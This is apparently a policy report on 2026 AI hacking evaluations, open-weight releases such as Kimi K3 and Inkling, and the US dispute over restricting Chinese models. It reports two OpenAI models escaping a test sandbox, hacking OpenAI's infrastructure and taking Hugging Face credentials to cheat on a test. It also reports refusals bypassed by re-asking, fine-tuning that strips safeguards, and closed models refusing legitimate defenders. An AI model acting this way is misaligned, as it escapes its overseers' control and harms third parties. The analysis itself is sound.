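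The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek, though repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs may differ.

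AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

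The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber ability as on par with that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten exploit-building tasks that had no stated criminal purpose.

GLM-5.2 was still well behind Mythos Preview in CAISI's run of ExploitBench, completing 21.4% of the possible steps towards a full exploit, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months is based on how long open models took to match closed models from before the big jump in April. Adding that lag to Mythos Preview's launch date suggests that open models would match it between August and November 2026, but AISI cautions that its result can't predict whether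 they will repeat that jump.

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Z.AI's later open model GLM-5.3 reached similar ability within eight months of Mythos Preview's launch, so the measured lag was a fairly good guide to when an open model would catch up.

Four months isn't long for repairing the world's software. Researchers conventionally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, so that the software's maintainers have time to fix it. If defenders have four months, and a maintainer takes the full 90 days to fix a flaw found at the start, users have about one month left to install the patch. Flaws found later leave them less time, or none.

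### Favoured companies and everyone else

Selective access gave AI companies a new kind of power over the security industry, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which could use the model to improve their security products before smaller competitors had it. Axios also pointed out that the developers profit from selling restricted access, so they have both commercial and safety reasons to favour this arrangement.

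In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of defenders (organisations, researchers and maintainers) would probably need the most advanced tools, when Glasswing had room for about 200 organisations. Outsiders still got some of the benefit, since everyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes. But a regional hospital gets no such help with its own booking system, and neither does a small company whose software no partner uses.

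Restrictions also hinder researchers who study what attackers may do next. One told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*) that he uses the leading models to see how hacking and manipulation are changing, and that he worried restrictions would leave defenders less able to anticipate threats. In a wider dispute that July, supporters of open weights included among their arguments that closed models had refused defenders' requests.

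How much the excluded defenders lost depends on how much better the model was than the alternatives. Axios noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs by other means, and that the security firm Aisle said its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests. If so, smaller defenders had other options, but so did attackers, and keeping Mythos Preview from the public prevented less harm than Anthropic supposed. However, the Firefox results suggest that the model had an advantage over public ones in April, at least for a team with the skill to use it.

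The arrangement also relies heavily on Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic decided how dangerous the model was, whom to admit and when its safeguards were good enough for Fable. In April it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be better placed to run the work. Under the rules in force in December, the US government helps to review applications for the highest tier, but Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw a member's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

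## Kimi K3: hosted first, weights eleven days later

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, began selling access to Kimi K3 through its own apps and API on 16 July 2026, and published the weights on 27 July. On launch day, it promised to release the weights to everyone, gave a date, and cited technical reasons for the wait. Anthropic, by contrast, had kept Mythos Preview's weights private and chosen who could use the model, to give defenders time.

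K3 was the strongest open-weight model of its time. It scored 57 on an index of general ability run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 60 for Claude Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 for the next-best open model, GLM-5.2, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026).

### What the eleven days were for

The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), said the company was working with hosting companies and open-source maintainers to "align technical details" and make the rollout reliable. vLLM (2026), a project that maintains free software for running models, said it had proposed the gap between the hosted launch and the release of the weights. It explained that when a developer launches a product and its weights together, the date keeps moving while the developer finishes its own work, and the maintainers have to keep up. With a gap,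 the developer can settle the final version first and give maintainers a fixed period for testing.

K3 needed this more than most models because of how it handles long inputs. A typical language model keeps a record of every token it has read, so a server can store the part for a shared opening document and reuse it across requests. Most of K3's attention layers instead keep a running summary that changes with each token. To reuse a summary, the server needs the version from the exact point where two requests diverge, and the summaries are too large to save at every possible point. vLLM and Moonshot had to write new code to reuse them without saving so many.

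Moonshot charges $3.00 per million input tokens, but only $0.30 per million for tokens it has already processed and stored. It reports that over 90% of the input in coding work is billed at the lower rate. At 90%, the average price is 0.9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $3.00 = $0.57 per million. A host that had to process all input afresh would struggle to match that price.

The gap also had commercial value for Moonshot, which was the only public seller of K3 for eleven days. But it had too little computing capacity to take full advantage, and it paused new sign-ups during the rush, according to the blog Interconnected. That shortage gave Moonshot a commercial reason to want the technical work done well, so that other hosts would be ready.

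In a safety delay, the developer tests the model or lets others test it, and a bad result could postpone or cancel the release. Moonshot set a deadline in advance for releasing K3's weights, and Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page showed a countdown to it. The announcement named no test that K3 still had to pass. It listed three limitations, including a tendency to make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, but none concerned misuse. Z.AI later cited safety as its reason for withholding GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

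The eleven-day gap could have helped safety, because outsiders could test K3 while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. British and American government evaluators published their results four days before the release, but Moonshot had not made the release depend on them.

A few partners, approved by both Moonshot and vLLM's team, tested K3 on their own systems before the release. The first LLaMA models leaked after Meta shared them with selected researchers, but a leak of K3 would have mattered much less because Moonshot was about to release the weights to everyone.

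### A licence aimed at hosts

Moonshot AI's licence is free and lets people use, change and sell K3, with two commercial conditions. First, a company that sells "Model as a Service" must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months. Selling "Model as a Service" means giving customers access to a model, for example through an API, with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. Second, products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

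The $20 million includes revenue unrelated to K3. Interconnected called the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. It is unlikely to affect most other companies. A bank can run K3 for its own staff without paying, and a software company can build K3 into one feature of its product, because neither is selling access to the model.

The hosting condition was new. Willison (2026) pointed out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, had added only the display rule to the permissive MIT licence. Meta used the same $20 million threshold for Muse Spark Open in October, but it also banned military and critical infrastructure uses. Moonshot's conditions protect its income but don't address misuse beyond requiring users to obey the law.

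Seven hosts were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights. Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. When anyone can host a model freely, competition tends to push the price down towards the cost of running it. The matching prices may therefore reflect revenue-sharing agreements, though high running costs could also explain them.

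In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their clouds, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026).

Interconnected argues that these agreements also make Moonshot easier for the US government to regulate. It is unclear whether American courts would let the government ban a free download, which may count as an exchange of information, but a contract with a Chinese company is plainly a business transaction, which sanctions can prohibit. This was a real risk in July, when Washington was debating restrictions on Chinese open models.

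### Who can run 1.56 terabytes

K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, according to NVIDIA, but all 2.8 trillion have to fit in memory. A high-end consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes would hold about 2% of the download.

On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, one user posted details of a private installation that used 16 Nvidia H200 chips in two servers, with about 103 gigabytes of weights on each chip. The model took 13 minutes to start, then produced about 17 tokens per second for a single request, or 147 per second across 54 simultaneous requests.

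Featherless, which has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells hosted access, put the price of buying this equipment at $740,000. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, wrote that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Renting requires far less money up front. On 28 July, the day after the release, the cloud company Hyperstack had K3 running on 32 older H100 chips at $64 an hour.

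Renting still rarely beats Moonshot's API on price. At $15 per million output tokens, the $64 hourly rent would buy about 4.3 million tokens from the API. Ignoring input charges, the rented chips would have to produce nearly 1,200 tokens per second around the clock to break even. The H200 user measured an eighth of that speed, but expected higher speeds with more simultaneous requests. Most organisations would need another reason to run K3 themselves, such as keeping their data private or fine-tuning the model.

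An attacker would pay about $1,500 at Hyperstack's rate to use K3 unsupervised for a day. K3 is too large for home computers, but a criminal group with a modest budget, some technical skill and a cloud account could run it. Retraining K3 would take more money and skill, but an attacker interested in hacking might not need to retrain it.

### The British and American tests

On 23 July, while K3 was still available only as a hosted service, UK AISI and CAISI published a study of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks and the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2.

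| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US closed models, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | None reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 never achieved it, but completed enough earlier steps to score 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

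K3's zero and its single complete attack both come from small samples. A model that could achieve code execution on one flaw in 20 would still score zero out of 41 about 12% of the time. One success in ten network attacks is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The evaluators concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it a way in.

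The evaluators turned off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the filters on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An attacker whose requests the best closed models refuse might therefore find K3 more useful, even though it was much less capable than those models in these tests.

GLM-5.2 is a better baseline for marginal risk because people could already download it. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average. It was apparently the first open-weight model to complete the attack, since the four earlier models that the evaluators say completed it were all closed. Releasing K3's weights therefore made a more capable model available for the public to download, and Moonshot's announcement set no limit for judging whether that increase in capability was acceptable.

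The tests probably understate what a determined attacker could do with the weights. The evaluators ran only some of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, did not cover biology, and reported no attempt to retrain the model. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss to be dangerous in both cyber and biology before publishing it. AISI planned to test K3 more fully once the weights were out, too late for the results to stop the release.

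### Why Chinese developers publish weights

According to Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Publishing the weights made Moonshot known abroad, which helped it find customers and investors. It also let other companies serve the models to users Moonshot didn't have enough chips for, and to users who would not send sensitive data to a Chinese company.

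Moonshot also sold access to the models whose weights it published. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported that the company passed that mark in early March 2026, a month after it released the open model K2.5. But other hosts also earned money from Moonshot's models, and the K3 licence is an attempt to recover some of it.

DeepSeek had shown how much attention an open release could bring. In January 2025 it published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on launch day under the MIT licence, which let other companies host the model without paying DeepSeek. Its V4-Pro is also open, and it costs far less to use than Claude Opus 4.5. AISI estimated that tasks both models always solved cost about $0.28 each with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5, at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking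 tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Webster adds that the Chinese government might welcome these releases because they put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut the American developers' prices while the US restricts China's access to chips.

### What Beijing wants to control

On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and openness. His next point was about ensuring "security and controllability", and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster infers from this that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Webster therefore disagrees with observers who took the call for openness as an endorsement of open weights whatever the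 risk.

Other signs from Beijing that month were also mixed. Just over a week before the launch, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Two days after the launch, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) celebrated K3.

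Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped K3's release, so officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would change their minds, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so; anyone can also use a downloaded model to attack Chinese networks.

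On 16 October China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said it aimed to keep AI "safe and controllable", and gave AI-written malicious code attacking critical infrastructure as an example of the risk, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The draft would ban exporting core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

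The proposal covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not their use through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Beijing mainly wanted to keep hold of the technology. The American order against Anthropic in June was meant to keep foreigners from using a dangerous ability, so it cut them off from models whose weights never left the company's control.

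*China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that open releases would get automatic licences under the draft. It also says an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is not shutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it could.

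The draft exempts technology already public through open source, which includes K3. Registration would therefore matter most before a model's first release, when the government could still stop it.

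## The July 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. American companies were increasingly building on these models because they were cheap and good enough. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cited Airbnb's chatbot, which runs on Qwen, and Cursor's coding agent, which runs on Kimi. Within a week, most of the American AI industry had signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic had explained why it did not sign.

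### What officials were considering

According to Axios' sources, officials had considered four measures the year before:

- adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist
- publishing a security advisory that would discourage companies from using Chinese models
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
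- using supply-chain rules against Chinese open models

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four, but some of those officials had since left. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

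Moonshot's K3 revived the idea of restricting open weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

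A ban on cloud hosting would probably have had more effect than a blacklisting. Z.AI was already on the Entity List when Hugging Face, an American company, ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 that same month, although Axios' source expected a listing to cut off American access to a developer's models. A hosting ban would have kept most American businesses from using K3, since few can run it themselves, but it would not have affected copies abroad.

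### The letter of 24 July

Microsoft organised the response, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison counted 235 companies that had signed it by early August. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X.

The letter begins with the economic argument that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a strong open model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. It says competition then spreads from model developers to cloud services and chips, which lowers costs. It adds that customers can keep their data, adapt the model to their work and avoid depending on one supplier. K3 only partly supports the claim about competition, since most of its first hosts charged the same as Moonshot.

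On security, the letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" because attackers already use advanced AI. A developer could also provide such models through a vetted scheme such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The argument favors open weights over such schemes if they leave out too many defenders or the models refuse defenders' requests.

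The letter also argues that openness may make AI safer, because many people can examine an open model and improve it. Closed models, it says, can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them concentrates the risk of failure. The letter compares open models with open-source software, but the comparison works better for finding faults than for repairing them. People who run a faulty web server want the repaired version because the fault puts them at risk, while people who use a model for crime want to keep the version with weak safeguards.

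The letter asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions on open models. It also asks them not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft, and to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted laws. It never mentions China, although Chinese developers made most of the strongest open models at the time.

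Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the signatories had commercial reasons to oppose a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and two of its big customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were trying to depend on it less. Replit, a coding platform that doesn't make its own models, benefits from cheaper ones. Hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which also signed, earn money by running models that others publish.

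OpenAI's interest is less obvious, because it mainly sells closed models. Forlini suggested that OpenAI feared officials would decide which models companies could offer, after it had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. But the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. If so, OpenAI signed a letter opposing a policy similar to the one it had encouraged. OpenAI and Google initially abstained and signed later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

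### Amodei's reply of 27 July

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that this danger hardly depends on whether weights are public, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. Open weights may increase this risk because developers can't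 monitor or withdraw them. But he thinks banning American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse them.

He proposed three measures instead.

Under the proposed chip controls, the US would stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. Amodei argues that China can't make enough chips itself to build more powerful models than the US. The controls would directly address his main fear and also slow the training of models outside US jurisdiction.

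**Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Amodei says distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, which lets Chinese developers partly escape the chip controls and come within months of the American frontier. People disagree about how much of those developers' progress it explains. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that distillation could explain away K3's performance. His doubt carries some weight because OpenAI would also benefit from a crackdown.

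**Mandatory testing** would require developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei accepts that this would work only if China took part. He thinks this is possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons.

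The testing proposal doesn't specify what happens when a model fails. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests limiting access to the American market to models that pass. The same standard would be harder for open models to meet, because their developers can't rely on filters or refusals to pass the tests. Amodei can therefore sincerely oppose a categorical ban on open weights and still support a test that would block the most capable open models.

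All three measures would also help Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with cheap Chinese ones. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its rivals, and a large company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a small one. But a ban would have protected Anthropic from competition more directly, as Amodei noted. Almost everyone in the dispute took a position that suited their business, so we can't judge who was right by looking at who stood to profit.

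### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The main disagreement was over security. Amodei rejected the letter's view that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was "at least as likely". Which side benefits more may well differ between software and biology.

In software, attackers and defenders can search the same program with the same model, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. A defender who gets the model first can fix a flaw before an attacker finds it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that someone has left unfixed, and repairs are slow, as Project Glasswing had shown. Giving everyone Mythos Preview on the same day would have left maintainers less time to make repairs.

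Amodei worries that capable models could let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. He thinks testing should settle whether this worry is justified. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss gave a more reassuring result in August 2025, but models have improved a great deal since then.

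The four-to-seven-month lag AISI measured in hacking is long enough to patch many serious flaws, but a similar lag in biology would be far too short, because defences there take years. A developer would need good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous biological ability, or that other defences, such as DNA order screening, are already working.

Attackers have also used Chinese AI since the dispute. Within days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which cites public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing network security that ran on a DeepSeek model. Defenders use such tools to find their own weaknesses, and the case shows that attackers benefit from them too. We can't tell from it which side benefits more, because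 a bank that uses the same tool to find and repair a flaw doesn't make the news.

### The Hugging Face breach

Supporters of open weights had a much better example that July, when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI was running the test with the models' safeguards off. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, escaped the isolated test environment by hacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, then gained access to some of Hugging Face's datasets and credentials.

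Hugging Face's investigators tried to use closed models to work out what had happened. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the attacking agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of days, and none of the sensitive data had to leave the company.

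Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, called the episode a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier (Ng, 2026, in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*). It does show that refusals can hurt defenders when they most need help, and that an open model can provide that help. It also shows that closed models are not automatically safe, since two of them carried out the attack while under their developer's control.

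But it doesn't support everything in the open letter. The letter says that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, yet Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to investigate an attack by some of the world's strongest models, which were several months ahead of it. The investigation involved reading logs, which takes less skill than breaking in. Preventing the breach might have taken a stronger model, but GLM-5.2 was already public, so the episode is weak evidence about whether releasing the weights of a stronger one would help defenders on balance. Uren, who opposed a ban, expected open models to be capable of a similar attack before long and thought people would remove the models' safeguards.

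Better access rules could have solved the refusal problem. OpenAI already ran its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, and Anthropic opened its own to applications in October. But even Anthropic's two-day target for a decision is too slow for a company that first applies during an attack. To help, such schemes would need to enrol likely targets in advance and lift the filters for them as soon as they needed it.

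Even good access rules would not have kept the data inside Hugging Face. The logs contained credentials and details of Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic keeps users' data by default under its scheme. The models that carried out the attack belonged to one of the companies that might have received the logs. A developer could reduce this problem by not keeping approved investigators' data, but it would then find it harder to detect misuse of its model.

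### Abusive images

Some of the best-documented harm from open weights involves much less capable models. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove online child sexual abuse material, examined a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 they thought most likely to be criminal, and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The people making such images favoured Stable Diffusion, an open image model that they could fine-tune and run on their own computers without outside filtering or moderation.

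The usual argument that open weights help defenders is weak here, because giving a victim or a police officer the same image model does not undo the harm. The need for hardware and expertise limits who can misuse K3, but making such images requires little of either. Neither the open letter nor Amodei's reply mentions these images. Restricting Chinese models would not have affected Stable Diffusion, because a British company, Stability AI, released it. Amodei's tests would probably not have covered it either, since he would apply them only to highly capable models, to check for cyber, biological and alignment risks.

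### What the government has decided

After the industry's protests, the administration backed away from a ban and turned to making American models more competitive, according to the New York Times report. As of mid-October it had not added any more Chinese model developers to the Entity List over distillation (Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). It has taken narrower steps:

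| Date in 2026 | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Review process for new models | Developers can submit models voluntarily |
| 24 July, made public in October | Order on DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies must stop buying its products and remove them |
| September | Advisory on distillation | Warns American developers and recommends defences |
| 19 November | Rule on advanced chips | Requires licences for data centres that supply significant computing to Chinese companies |

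The DeepSeek order has the same date as the open letter, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), though the government announced it three months later. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

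In the advisory, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and call this the core of the companies' development strategy. This is far less than the 40 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 4 Scout, but developers can use distilled answers late in training, when a small amount of good data may matter a lot. Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut the reasoning others could extract from its models by 90 to 99%. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser who had accused the closed developers of trying to eliminate their open competitors, suggested that such defences made government action less urgent.

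The November rule comes closest to what Amodei asked for. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it closes a route by which Chinese companies rented advanced chips in other countries and requires licences to export such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. But it was not mainly a response to the dispute over open weights. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive.

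The rule can't affect weights that are already public, but it may delay new ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.AI, which had been expected to launch GLM-5.5 in November, may now have to wait until 2027, and that Moonshot's gap between releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Such delays would give defenders more time with closed models before open equivalents appear.

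If the US slows Chinese releases without producing good open models of its own, users elsewhere will still choose from what Chinese developers have published. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) therefore wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety standards. He also argues that China would take American proposals for safety rules on open models more seriously if the US had leading models subject to them.

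Members of Congress want to go further than the administration on government purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar the whole federal government from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's draft defence bill would apply a similar ban to the Defense Department and extend it to models substantially derived from Chinese ones by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Neither had become law by mid-October. Under the defence bill, an American company whose product uses a fine-tuned version of Kimi could keep selling the product to private customers, but would have to rebuild it on another model to sell it to the military.

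## Thinking Machines' Inkling: a plan for opening weights in steps

While Washington debated whether to restrict open weights, Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, set out how it would decide when to publish its own. The company had announced its first model in *Inkling* (2026) on 15 July and published the full weights the same day. It also previewed a lighter model, Inkling-Small, and promised to release its weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It released them on 30 July under the same Apache 2.0 licence as Inkling.

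Thinking Machines explained its reasoning a day later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company calls safe open-weight models public goods because they let many people shape AI and inspect the choices its makers built in. But it also asks whether society would be safer if everyone could download a model with superhuman hacking skills, and concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is not safe.

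### Two questions and a rule

Thinking Machines wants developers to ask whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. Assessing the model means testing which harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can use it, and what happens once someone removes its guardrails. The company also hopes to separate dangerous abilities from general ones, but considers this an unsolved research problem.

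Readiness means having several layers of defence. For example, organisations patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, while researchers build tools that use AI to strengthen defences at scale. A model that is too dangerous to publish in spring could therefore be acceptable by autumn if defenders had repaired most of the flaws it could exploit.

Defenders prepare by working with capable models, but every widening of access also lets in more potential attackers. Thinking Machines therefore plans to widen access in stages and at each one to "choose the most open option the evidence supports". Under this rule, a developer without evidence keeps the weights closed, but once the evidence is good enough, it needs a reason to keep withholding them.

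### How the company assessed Inkling

Inkling has 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active for each token, and Inkling-Small has 276 billion, with 12 billion active. Neither was among the strongest models of its time, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether releasing their weights would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models. It did not think a lack of new dangerous abilities was enough to rule this out. Inkling accepts images and sound as well as text, and people can customise it easily, so it might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use.

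The internal tests had three parts. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured both what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages, as text, images and audio. The company reported results in line with other open-weight models on all three.

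Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

| Organisation | Area |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that breaks the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Loss of control, including scheming, sabotage and whether the model notices it is being tested |

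The company also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case, using an approach it credited to OpenAI. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

General benchmarks support this. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, which people could already download, scores 82.7% on a test of command-line work, while Inkling scores 63.8%. Axios reports that the company also used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. A model that learned partly from public models is less likely to have a dangerous ability they lack, though it still could.

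The model card gives much less detail about the dangerous abilities themselves. It contains no scores for weapons or hacking, only for how well the model resists harmful requests. On one such test, FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78%, compared with 36% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. This helps a company building a chatbot, but someone who wants to misuse the model can remove the refusals, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to do so. The company says in the card that it tested versions with their refusals suppressed. OpenAI had gone further with gpt-oss by also training it in biology and hacking and publishing the scores.

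Ease of use is also harder to judge than the company's conclusion suggests. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that the smaller model scores 40 on Artificial Analysis' general index, one point below Inkling. Its compressed version needs 180 gigabytes of memory and one Nvidia B300 chip, while Inkling's needs 600 gigabytes and four chips. Many more people can therefore run a model of nearly the same ability, yet the two cards' safety sections are almost word for word the same.

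### The steps between closed and open

Thinking Machines describes four kinds of partial access, each meant to do a particular job:

- **Early API access for defenders** lets them find weaknesses and patch them before the model reaches the public. The company's example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing.
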